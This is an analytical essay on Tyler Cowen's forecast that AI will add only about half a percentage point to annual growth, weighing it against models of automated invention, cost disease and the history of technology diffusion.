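# Tyler Cowen and progress-studies writers on why AI will not make invention instantaneous

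## What Cowen predicts and what he is answering

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-founder of the blog Marginal Revolution. In 2019 he and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an essay in *The Atlantic* that named "progress studies", the study of what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. A movement of writers and researchers has since grown up around the name. Its better-known members include Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, and the economist Matt Clancy. People in the movement tend to think that progress is slower than it needs to be and that better institutions and regulations would speed it up. Cowen has high hopes for AI, but he expects very capable AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth.

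The idea Cowen is answering is older than progress studies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

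Good's sentence is about who does the inventing. It supports the claim that further invention would be almost immediate only if thinking is the slow part of invention, so that nothing else holds back a new product once thinking is fast and plentiful. If the economy then adopts new products as fast as they arrive, output should grow at rates no country has ever seen. Cowen argues about growth rates rather than about Good, usually against people who expect explosive growth, meaning sustained growth of about 20 per cent a year or more. But he attacks the same assumption about thinking, and he could accept nearly everything Good wrote about machines without giving up his half-point forecast.

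Many people expect very fast growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay *Situational Awareness*, on 30 per cent or more. The two economists think double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and offer 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Cowen's forecast for the United States, about 2.5 per cent, is below even that baseline. It is also close to the bottom of the range Anthropic has published. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), lists the company's three scenarios as 2.4 per cent a year ("modest"), 5.4 per cent ("substantial") and 15.4 per cent ("extreme").

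### The forecast from 2024 to 2026

Cowen gave the figure in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel at Progress Conference 2024, which Patel released on 9 January 2025 as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans*. Patel opened by asking why AI would not bring growth of 20 per cent or more. Cowen replied that government, health care, education and the nonprofit sector make up about half of the American economy (he called his numbers guesses), that they will use AI badly, and that replacing them will take perhaps 30 years. He added that more intelligence makes every other constraint tighter. He expected a boost of "something like half a percentage point a year", which over 30 to 40 years would make "an enormous difference" and transform the world, though people would hardly notice it in any given year.

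A sluggish half of the economy cannot by itself explain an estimate as low as half a point of extra growth. Even if that half gained nothing from AI, the other half would have to grow only one point faster for the whole economy to grow half a point faster. If the responsive half grew ten points faster, total growth would rise by about five points, at least at first. Cowen's estimate therefore requires bottlenecks (inputs or steps that are scarce or slow and so limit the whole process) to limit growth in the responsive half too, and he believes they do. When Patel asked him what the specific bottlenecks were, he pointed at the audience and answered, "Humans."

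Patel also raised an objection that applies to all of progress studies. If fixing a few institutions, such as the agency that funds American medical research, could noticeably raise growth, how could adding billions of brilliant, hard-working minds barely raise it? Cowen answered that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that law, regulation and the supply of energy limit what extra intelligence can do. His position is consistent, because someone who thinks institutions are the scarce input should expect a lot from fixing them and much less from adding intelligence. It leaves open whether the new minds could help fix the institutions, though Cowen doubts that people will let them.

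On 3 February 2025 Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, put the whole case in nine points:

1. Sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time (the "cost disease"), and these are the sectors that will adopt AI slowly.
2. The more productive AI becomes, the more human bottlenecks matter, from drug approval to workers who hate AI.
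3. In some joint work the weakest performer sets the productivity of the team (the "O-ring model"), and soon that performer will be the human.
4. AI is not simply more labour, more capital or higher total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), so the standard growth models will not give reliable answers.
5. New technologies usually spread more slowly than the most sophisticated observers expect; electricity arguably took up to forty years.
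6. Growth has stayed remarkably close to 2 per cent a year for reasons nobody fully understands, so nobody should be confident in a forecast far from it.
7. AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth.
8. Market prices do not point to a very rapid transformation.
9. None of this comes from pessimism about what AI models can do.

Most of these points are reasons to expect a small number, not a way to calculate one. Cowen calls the half point "very much a guess", and his fourth point implies that no existing model could have produced it. His forecast combines the views of two groups of experts. In his ninth point, he takes roughly the average of what people in the field tell him about the technology, but sides with the people who study diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version to general use, on how fast that happens. He told Patel that most economists are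 "asleep" to the promise of strong AI, and that people who build AI are "basically totally wrong" about diffusion.

Cowen has held the same view since. In July 2025 he gave *The Economist* a shorter version of his argument, which he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*. He said that the stronger the AI, the more the weaknesses of the other inputs act as constraints, whether those are energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions or "human stupidity". On 21 May 2026 he gave a keynote at a summit in New York. According to the video's description, which a blogger copied in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit the rise in growth to an increase from about 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

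Cowen's fullest recent statement is his interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana, published by Sana as *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. Sana gives no date, but Cowen says GPT-5.6 is coming out soon, which suggests mid-2026. In the interview he comes closest to deriving his estimate. He says better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998, so a gain of that size is possible. He argues that AI is far better than the technology of the 1990s, but its quality is not the bottleneck, so "we're stuck at 0.5%, give or take".

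This is weak support for a numerical forecast. Coyle estimates that broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, and using her figure for the analogy would double the forecast. It is also not obvious why people's capacity to absorb a technology should yield the same half point in both periods, when AI can do some of the absorbing itself. Cowen concedes something like this for call centres, which he expects to be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but says they are a small part of the economy.

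AI models improved enormously between the first of these statements and the last, and Cowen told Patel that they had already progressed faster than he expected, but his figure did not change. I think the fairer reading is that this follows from his argument, since better AI is no reason to revise the figure if the quality of AI is not what limits growth. A critic could instead say that he was anchored to his original figure.

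One exchange in that interview bears on the AI proofs in mathematics that came later, in October and November 2026. Hellermark asked about the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Cowen expected AI to solve many of them. He then asked what anyone would do with the solutions, since living standards do not rise until people convert ideas "into stuff", and regulation, testing and distrust slow that step. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which fits what he expected of the models but is little evidence for or against the half point.

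His blog posts from the autumn also combine enthusiasm for the models with doubts about the setting in which they are used. In September, Cowen (2026) wrote in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* that he expects the benefits of AI to economic science to be "enormous". On 20 November, in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, Cowen (2026) quoted a report in *The Economist* that an AI verifier had found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written economics papers. On 1 December, in *AI is about to expose you*, Cowen (2026) complained of people who hand in an AI's work without revising or even checking it, which is a human bottleneck.

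### What half a point amounts to

Output that grows at a rate *g* for *t* years increases by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*t*. Cowen speaks of 30 to 40 years, so 35 is a reasonable value for *t*.

| Growth a year | Output after 35 years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 35 |
| 2.5% | 2.37 | 28 |
| 4% | 3.9 | 18 |
| 10% | 28 | 7 |
| 20% | about 590 | 4 |

As the bottom row shows, someone who expects explosive growth has to expect output to reach 590 times today's level. Davies (2026) points out in *mathematics and compounding* that if AI replaces every lawyer in the world by 2030, it cannot replace them all again in 2031. Replacing them would raise output once, whereas growth of 20 per cent a year for decades needs a new increase every year, each larger than the last. Someone could expect astonishing things from AI, and even a few years of very fast growth, without expecting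 output to rise that far.

But the second row is awkward for Cowen, because few people would call the gain it shows a transformation of the entire world. After 35 years, the economy with AI is about 19 per cent larger than the economy without it (2.37 divided by 2.0), compared with 16 per cent after 30 years and 22 per cent after 40. That is worth having, and Cowen tells Hellermark that it would be enough to fix America's budget deficit problem. But it brings living standards forward by only seven years, since people would reach in year 28 the income they would otherwise have reached in year 35.

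In the nine-point post, Cowen says compounding will make the world "very different a few decades out". At 2.5 per cent growth it would, but most of the difference would come from the 2 per cent that he considers normal anyway. For AI to double output relative to that path in 35 years, it would have to add about two points a year to growth, which is four times his forecast and at the lower end of the baseline that Moll and Imas propose. So either "enormous" is an exaggeration or most of the difference AI makes will be in things that output figures don't measure.

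### New goods and growth statistics

Cowen takes the second option. He tells Hellermark that radical technologies let people do things they could not do before, and that growth rates measure such changes poorly. His example is a cure for pancreatic cancer. To calculate real growth, statisticians have to separate changes in quantity from changes in price, which requires a price in both years, but the cure had no price last year. In Cowen's words, its price fell "from infinity to some finite sum", which cannot be expressed as a sensible percentage.

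As an invented example, suppose 60,000 Americans a year buy the cure at $100,000 each. They spend $6 billion, about 0.02 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, and some of that replaces spending on older treatments. The patients would surely value their lives at far more than the price, but almost none of that surplus enters the growth rate. The growth rate also misses gains in free time. Cowen thinks many workers now use AI to finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes and quietly keep the difference as leisure.

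Cowen is right that measured growth understates the value of new goods, so his two statements are compatible. Measured output could be 19 per cent higher while people live ten years longer. But the historical growth rate of 2 per cent a year also leaves out much of the value of earlier new goods, such as antibiotics and air travel. Cowen's word "enormous" is therefore justified only if AI produces more unmeasured benefit than earlier technologies did. A cure for most fatal diseases, which he expects within about 40 years, would probably qualify, but his half-point estimate for growth doesn't support that expectation.

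The argument also has a weakness, because bottlenecks and mismeasurement would both produce low measured growth but have opposite implications for whether AI makes invention fast. Cures arrive slowly if bottlenecks explain the low rate, but if mismeasurement explains it, they could arrive very fast and barely show up in the statistics. Someone who expects a burst of invention could therefore attribute Cowen's number to mismeasurement and accept it without changing their view.

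A few years of 20 per cent growth would refute the forecast outright, but it is far harder to distinguish a half-point rise in growth from no rise, or from a one-point rise. Since the Second World War, annual American growth has had a standard deviation of roughly two percentage points. If the years were independent, it would take about 64 of them for a half-point rise in the average to equal two standard errors. Even then, one would have to know how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Productivity data for particular industries could provide an answer sooner, but so far they do not settle much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Both Cowen and those who think the boom has not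 started yet would expect these findings.

Hellermark asks Cowen what would raise his estimate to 2 per cent or more. Cowen says he would revise it immediately if he saw the most inefficient institutions "leaping on the AI bandwagon" and trying as hard as they could to build AI into what they do. He sees no logical barrier to that but thinks it highly unlikely. This may be a better test than the growth figures, because adoption by hospitals, universities and government offices could show that he is wrong well before those figures do.

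## Economic theory on why one slow step holds back the rest

### Cost disease

A few slow institutions can hold back a whole economy through an effect called cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. Meanwhile, factories become more productive and raise wages, so concert halls have to pay musicians more or lose them to other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to radios, and people who still want concerts spend a growing share of their income on them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies this idea to AI. They argue that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

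Suppose the half of the American economy that Cowen expects to use AI badly grows at 2 per cent a year, however capable AI becomes. The other half then has to grow at 3 per cent for the whole economy to grow at 2.5 per cent, but at 38 per cent, doubling about every 26 months, for the whole economy to grow at 20 per cent.

Even that would probably not be enough for long. The fast half's prices would fall relative to the slow half's, and its share of spending would depend on how buyers respond. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in a good's relative price raises the relative quantity people buy by only about 5 per cent, so they spend less on it. With that elasticity, and the two halves still growing at 38 and 2 per cent, total growth falls from 20 per cent to 8.5 per cent after five years and 3.7 per cent after ten,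 when the fast half makes up less than 5 per cent of spending. With the same technology but an elasticity of 2, buyers shift their spending towards the cheaper goods, the fast half comes to make up most of the economy, and total growth rises above 31 per cent by year ten.

Computing falls somewhere between them. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In Jones's slides for a talk of the same title, information technology stays between about 3 and 4.5 per cent of American output from 1985 on. At an elasticity of 2, it would have taken over the economy. People kept finding new uses for cheap computing, which kept its share from shrinking towards nothing.

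Patel objected that cost disease should not apply to AI. He argued that musicians' pay rises because sectors compete for a limited number of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop and restaurant a thousand times the workers. Cowen replied that wages are only one instance of his general point about constraints. When intelligence becomes plentiful, additional intelligence is worth less and the other inputs matter more. I think Patel is right about the wage mechanism and Cowen is right that other constraints remain, since a barbershop with a thousand barbers still has the same chairs and customers. But Cowen's general argument doesn't establish how large the effect is. The value of extra intelligence falls more slowly the better it can substitute for the other inputs.

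Some critics call Cowen's reasoning a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, after the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. This is a little unfair, since Cowen says that the value of extra intelligence falls, not that demand for it is fixed. But the critics are right that people would find new uses for cheap intelligence, as the history of computing suggests. Some of those uses would save the scarce inputs, as when better engineering cuts the energy a factory needs.

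### The O-ring model and the value of able people

While cost disease concerns whole sectors, the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, concerns people working on one product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked (Conversable Economist, 2026). In the model, the chance that a product works equals the chances of success at each step multiplied together.

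If a product takes ten steps and a person gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, the whole thing works about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, the success rate rises to 90 per cent, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it. This is what Cowen means when he says the human will soon be the weakest performer. Perfecting one step adds about four percentage points when people do every step, but ten when only one human step is left, so the better the AI, the more an employer gains by replacing or retraining the person who does that step.

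Cowen also doubts that intelligence is what successful teams lack. Alex Tabarrok, his co-writer at Marginal Revolution, had argued that very able workers are extremely scarce. As Patel summarised the argument, if one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has about 164,000 of them, and they go into finance and technology, while Taiwan's go into semiconductors. On that view, having a thousand times more such people would change a great deal. Cowen answered that the return to IQ in wages is "amazingly low". He said very successful people are strong in eight or nine ways and exceptional in one, and that this combination is scarce. When Patel said that AI could be conscientious too, Cowen agreed that it would be but did not change his half-point growth estimate.

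Wages are weak evidence here because an inventor's pay is only a small part of what everyone else gains from the invention, and because wage data compare existing workers with one another, which reveals little about the effect of adding a thousand copies of the best. The low return to IQ is also in tension with Kremer's O-ring model, in which employers put workers of similar skill together and small differences in skill then lead to large differences in pay. Cowen can reconcile the two if IQ is only a minor part of skill, which seems to be his view. But then the low return to IQ applies only to AI that is merely clever, and he expects AI to be more than that.

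The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Noahpinion quotes, has made a more radical conjecture. He thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improving it is like making a ball rounder and eventually changes almost nothing. Cowen's argument would work even if intelligence had no upper limit, provided that something else is scarce.

A similar dispute concerns numbers of people. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agree on what standard growth theory implies. As Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of the research group Epoch, explained it, doubling the workers and machines doubles output even if nobody has a new idea. But twice as many researchers also find more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at the same time, so output more than doubles. If a richer economy then supports more people, growth keeps accelerating. That loop broke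 in modern times because human populations can grow by only a few per cent a year. AI could restore it, because firms can buy more digital workers as they get richer.

Cowen rejects the theory, including the version by Charles Jones, as "far too much a one-factor model". He told Patel that he was not sure doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. He cited Renaissance Florence, which produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people. He also pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, even though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. Patel asked whether a world of 100 million or a billion people could have reached today's level of technology. Cowen said no, but called the relation "oddly asymmetric" because a shrinking population can destroy an economy, while a growing one does not help in proportion.

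If Cowen is right, the case for explosive growth loses its main support. But Florence shows only that a small population can achieve a great deal when institutions and talent come together, not that a thousand more such cities would have added little.

### Automating invention

Matt Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, explains the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones with a staircase. Each step up lets civilisation harness ten times as much energy, and each takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If people do all the inventing and their number doubles every century (0.7 per cent growth a year), every step takes a century.

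Now suppose that robots do all the inventing and that an economy with ten times the energy can build ten times the robots. Each new step needs twice the work but has ten times the workers, so it takes a fifth of the time. If the first step takes 100 years, the next three take 20 years, 4 years and less than 1 year. All the steps after the first, however many there are, would fit into 25 years. This acceleration depends on robots multiplying faster than invention gets harder. With four times the robots at each step, the times would only halve, and with less than twice the robots, progress would slow down. I. J. Good's "last invention" belongs to this all-robot case.

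In the more realistic version, invention consists of a huge number of essential tasks, and each year machines take over 2.3 per cent of the tasks that people still do. People can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, so the labour available for each remaining task grows by 3 per cent a year, 2.3 points from automation and 0.7 from population growth. Each step needs twice as much labour as the last, and labour growing at 3 per cent takes about 23 years to double, so each step takes that long. After a century people do only a tenth of the original tasks, but a step still takes about 23 years. Clancy compares this to a class project in which nobody may leave until the slowest student has finished.

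So growth does not accelerate forever unless machines can do every task. But with Clancy's illustrative numbers, a step comes every 23 years, more than four times the human-only pace. If output rose in line with energy, growth would go from about 2.3 per cent a year to about 10 per cent, the kind of growth that Cowen thinks will not happen. For the model to add only half a percentage point to annual growth, machines would have to take over about 0.15 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, a fifteenth of Clancy's rate.

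The version that Clancy used in the debate is closer to the historical record. In that version, machines take over 1 per cent of tasks a year, which frees just enough people to offset research getting 1 per cent harder, and growth stays at 2 per cent. If the difficulty of research rises in proportion to progress, 2.5 per cent growth would need automation at 1.25 per cent a year. Under this model, which is of a kind Cowen distrusts, his forecast implies that AI will speed up automation by a quarter. That seems low for machines as capable as the ones he expects.

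### Whether AI's strengths can replace its weaknesses

Clancy says his most critical assumption is that every task is essential. Suppose machines can analyse data without help but only people can run experiments. If researchers could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, growth would accelerate as if machines could do both. Clancy thinks no such substitution is possible for a large subset of research tasks.

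Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts a number on the possibility. He makes the pace of progress proportional to

(average of *r*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*), with *θ* below zero,

where *r* is the output at each research task. The lower *θ* is, the more the worst-performed tasks drag down the result. At *θ* = −1 this is the harmonic mean, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

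Machines take about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress at *θ* = −1 would speed up by a factor of only (2/3)^−2, or 2.25. If only AI became infinitely productive, and it did half of those tasks while microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings accounted for the rest, the factor would be 1.44. Cowen's forecast amounts to a factor of 1.25. Even infinitely productive AI could therefore leave growth not far above his forecast, as long as it did only tasks that machines already do.

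The results change when AI takes over tasks from human researchers. With infinitely capable AI, automating a quarter of those tasks makes research up to 4 times faster. A tenfold gain requires automating about half, and automating 90 per cent makes research up to 225 times faster. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He also warns of a "double bottleneck", because slow progress in some fields limits how much the economy gains from fast progress in others.

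The same algebra gives a ceiling on output. Suppose that people start out doing every task, that all tasks matter equally, that AI output is unlimited wherever AI can do the work, and that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise at most by these factors:

| Share of tasks left to people | No substitution | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | no ceiling |
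| 25% | 4 | 16 | no ceiling |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

In the debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent, given AI that can do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent. They defined this as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu argued that AI could raise output by one or two orders of magnitude even if it could never do a quarter of all tasks. The table gives a sixteenfold ceiling for that case at an elasticity of 0.5, so his claim holds even with fairly strong bottlenecks. But a sixteenfold rise means growth of 32 per cent a year if it takes a decade, 10 per cent if it takes thirty years, and less than 3 per cent if it takes a century. Besiroglu accepts this, and says that a sceptic has to show that automation will take something like a century. He expects it to take decades, and expects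 investors to put their money into automating whichever tasks are holding back the rest.

Clancy replied that all of this was true before. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human computers, firms had a strong incentive to automate the remaining work, and research spending rose, yet growth stayed at about 2 per cent. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including raw materials, crops that take a season to grow, audiences who want live performers, licensing rules, and rival advertisers whose uses of AI would mostly cancel out. He thinks these could prevent explosive growth together, though no single one would be enough. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each replaced a small piece of production and forced firms to reorganise around it, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once, and more with additional computing power. The historical record is good evidence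 about piecemeal automation but weaker evidence about a machine that can do nearly any job, because no such machine has existed.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to estimate the pace from that record. They use a weak-link model, in which every task is essential and the scarcest one limits output. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so most of the gain from automation comes from moving tasks to machines, which improve quickly. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have disappeared. To measure which tasks machines took over and when, they queried ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

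The two economists then simulate a future in which AI automates both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, a rate Cowen expects about half a century earlier. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. An earlier draft, shared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), had output 19 per cent above its no-acceleration path by 2060, about what an extra half point of growth a year would produce. The economists warn that their numbers may still change.

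Critics dispute the simulation's assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve tasks in general, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also does not distinguish ideas that improve AI itself, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. And it has no stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Coey concedes that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects mainly to the timing. He expects automation to happen earlier, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider.

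Each of these changes would speed up the automation of the slow tasks. Whether AI also needs to do those tasks itself depends on the elasticity, and the evidence so far favours the economists. Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found *θ* below zero in all of them and near −1 in the typical field. But they estimated it from differences among people on research teams, not among machines. If an AI could simulate a drug or a rocket well enough to make most tests of it unnecessary, analysis would be replacing experiment to a degree that data on human teams could not show. Jones proposes measuring this directly by varying how well AI and people perform each task in a research project and recording how much the final result changes.

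## What past technologies, growth figures and forecasts show

Cowen distrusts growth models, so he bases much of his case on history. He expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies that worked long before they changed how most people lived.

### Steam, electricity and computers

Jason Crawford set out the historical argument at length in his newsletter, Roots of Progress, after hearing Cowen speak at Progress Conference 2024. He begins with Thomas Newcomen, who built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Someone watching it might have correctly predicted that engines would make horses obsolete, but engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains. Farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries after Newcomen built his engine.

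Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, so it could drive a pump but not turn a millstone. It used so much fuel that it paid only where coal was cheap, and it was too heavy to move. James Watt and others fixed most of these problems, but steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil. Tractors became practical for most farms only with the internal combustion engine. For a while railways even increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get from the station to the door.

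Most of these delays came from faults in the engine, so steam fits poorly with Cowen's claim that the quality of AI is not what holds it back. Steam engines took two centuries to improve, and AI is improving much faster. In October 2024, Crawford wrote that AI had little ability to check facts. In Sana's mid-2026 interview, Cowen said it was already smart enough to fact-check an article.

Electric motors are a better precedent because the motors worked, but factories had to change to get the most from them. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor achieved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Crawford says this took about fifty years, and Cowen says electricity took up to forty.

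*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, broadly supports Cowen and the progress-studies writers. Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many old factories were still profitable, so their owners had little reason to rebuild. In the 1920s productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points, and David linked about half of that to electric motors. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, the motors added about 0.6 points to overall growth, close to Cowen's figure for AI.

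Cowen's other precedent is the computer boom of 1995 to 1998, and his estimate that it added half a percentage point to growth is probably a little low. The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that productivity growth had risen by about one point between the first and second halves of the decade, and they credited information technology with about two-thirds of that rise. Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, gives a figure of one point, which is closer to the whole rise than to information technology's share of it.

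Both precedents suggest that half a point is a reasonable estimate of a major technology's effect, but they don't show that the effect can last for the 30 to 40 years Cowen has in mind. The computer boom faded after about a decade. According to the think tank ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), American output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by only 1.6 per cent a year after that. To add half a point for 35 years, AI would have to produce several such booms in a row.

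### Which experts to trust

Cowen's rule of trusting AI researchers on capability and scholars of diffusion on speed is sensible when capability does not affect how fast a technology spreads. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI might write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, retrain the staff and deal with the regulator. The better AI gets at this work, the less useful the history of electric motors is for predicting how fast AI will spread.

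Cowen told Patel that people who study diffusion "never think there will be rapid takeoff". If they would be sceptical of any technology, their scepticism about AI is only weak evidence. But Cowen also gave Hellermark evidence from the present: Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring teams to teach businesses how to use AI, which they would hardly need to do if AI could handle its own adoption.

Hellermark objected that AI has already spread much faster than electricity, since probably more than half of knowledge workers began using it within two or three years. Cowen accepts that AI will take less than forty years. However, usage figures include adopters who have not reorganised anything, such as a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, or someone who uses AI to draft the same memos for the same meetings.

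### Two per cent growth and its exceptions

Cowen also points to the steadiness of American growth, saying that it has been far from 2 per cent in remarkably few years. He is wrong about individual years, since output fell by about 13 per cent in 1932 and rose by almost 19 per cent in 1942. Growth has been steady only in output per person averaged over decades, at about 2 per cent a year since around 1870. Total output grew faster for most of that time because the population was growing too.

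This record is still a serious problem for anyone who expects explosive growth. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during those years, and none of them permanently raised the average growth rate. Something in the economy may prevent faster growth, as Cowen suspects, or each new technology may have arrived as the gains from older ones were running out. In the second case, growth might fall without AI. If it would have fallen to 1 per cent and AI raised it to 2.5 per cent, AI would have added 1.5 percentage points, even though measured growth would match Cowen's prediction.

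Long-stable growth rates have also changed before. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* quotes the economist Steven Landsburg, who says that until a couple of hundred years ago almost everyone lived on the equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. Western incomes then began to grow by about 0.75% a year. An economist in 1700 with perfect records would have had thousands of years of evidence against such growth.

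Patel made the same point by asking what Cowen would have said to a farmer in 2000 BC who argued that bottlenecks would prevent modern growth. Cowen replied that he would have told the farmer it would take a long time, and that the farmer would have agreed. He added that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically only about 1.5 per cent a year.

Whether that figure helps him depends on how one compares growth rates. If growth had been 0.1 per cent before, the Industrial Revolution added only 1.4 percentage points but multiplied growth by fifteen. Adding 1.4 points to today's 2 per cent gives 3.4 per cent, while multiplying it by fifteen gives 30 per cent. People who expect explosive growth usually think in multiples, while Cowen thinks in points. There have been too few such accelerations to show which is right.

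### China's decades of fast growth

Patel's other counter-example was China, which grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen answered that China started from an income of about $200 per person. A country that poor can buy machines and copy methods that other countries have tested, whereas the United States has to invent most of what would make it richer. He added that China is still a middle-income country, only a little richer per person than Mexico.

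This explains why China had so much room to grow, but China's growth also shows that people and institutions can absorb change much faster than they do in America today. If AI produces good ideas faster than firms can use them, rich countries will also have a backlog of unused ideas, making them a little more like China in 1980.

Even so, China is a poor precedent for growth of 20 or 30 per cent. It had an enormous backlog, cheap labour and a government that pushed investment to around 40 per cent of output, yet it averaged only about 10 per cent a year. Coyle compares China's rise to Anthropic's extreme scenario, but the 15.4 per cent growth in that scenario is much faster. Over 25 years, an economy would grow to 11 times its original size at 10 per cent and 36 times at 15.4 per cent.

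### Crawford's middle position

Crawford agrees with Cowen about the next few years but expects much faster growth in the long run. *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter of his 2025 book, divides history into stone, agricultural and industrial ages. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a per cent a year in the first, a fraction of a per cent in the second and single-digit percentages in the third. If the pattern continues, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and he thinks AI is the best candidate to start it.

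Crawford expects the AI transition to take decades because each new age begins with the tools of the old one. The transition to farming, which spread at about one kilometre a year, took thousands of years, and the transition to industry took centuries. For now, people have to adapt AI to each new use, so the transition can go only as fast as they do this. Crawford estimates that by about 2037 the United States will have enough computing power to give every American the equivalent of 100 human brains. He still expects most sectors to take decades to transform, which implies that he does not think computing power is the main constraint.

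Growth would speed up later if machines could do all the work, because the economy could then grow as fast as it could build more machines. Crawford's long-run forecast therefore depends on the weak-link model eventually no longer applying to AI.

Crawford's view and Cowen's would be hard to tell apart for some time. If growth rose evenly from 2 to 10 per cent over 40 years, output after ten years would be only about 5 per cent higher than with Cowen's steady 2.5 per cent. After 40 years, it would be almost four times as high.

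### What market prices can reveal

Cowen told Patel in October 2024 that interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", and he took this as evidence that investors did not expect very rapid growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In the simplest model,

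*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If *γ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 20 per cent raises the real interest rate by 18 points. Nothing close to that had happened when Cowen spoke.

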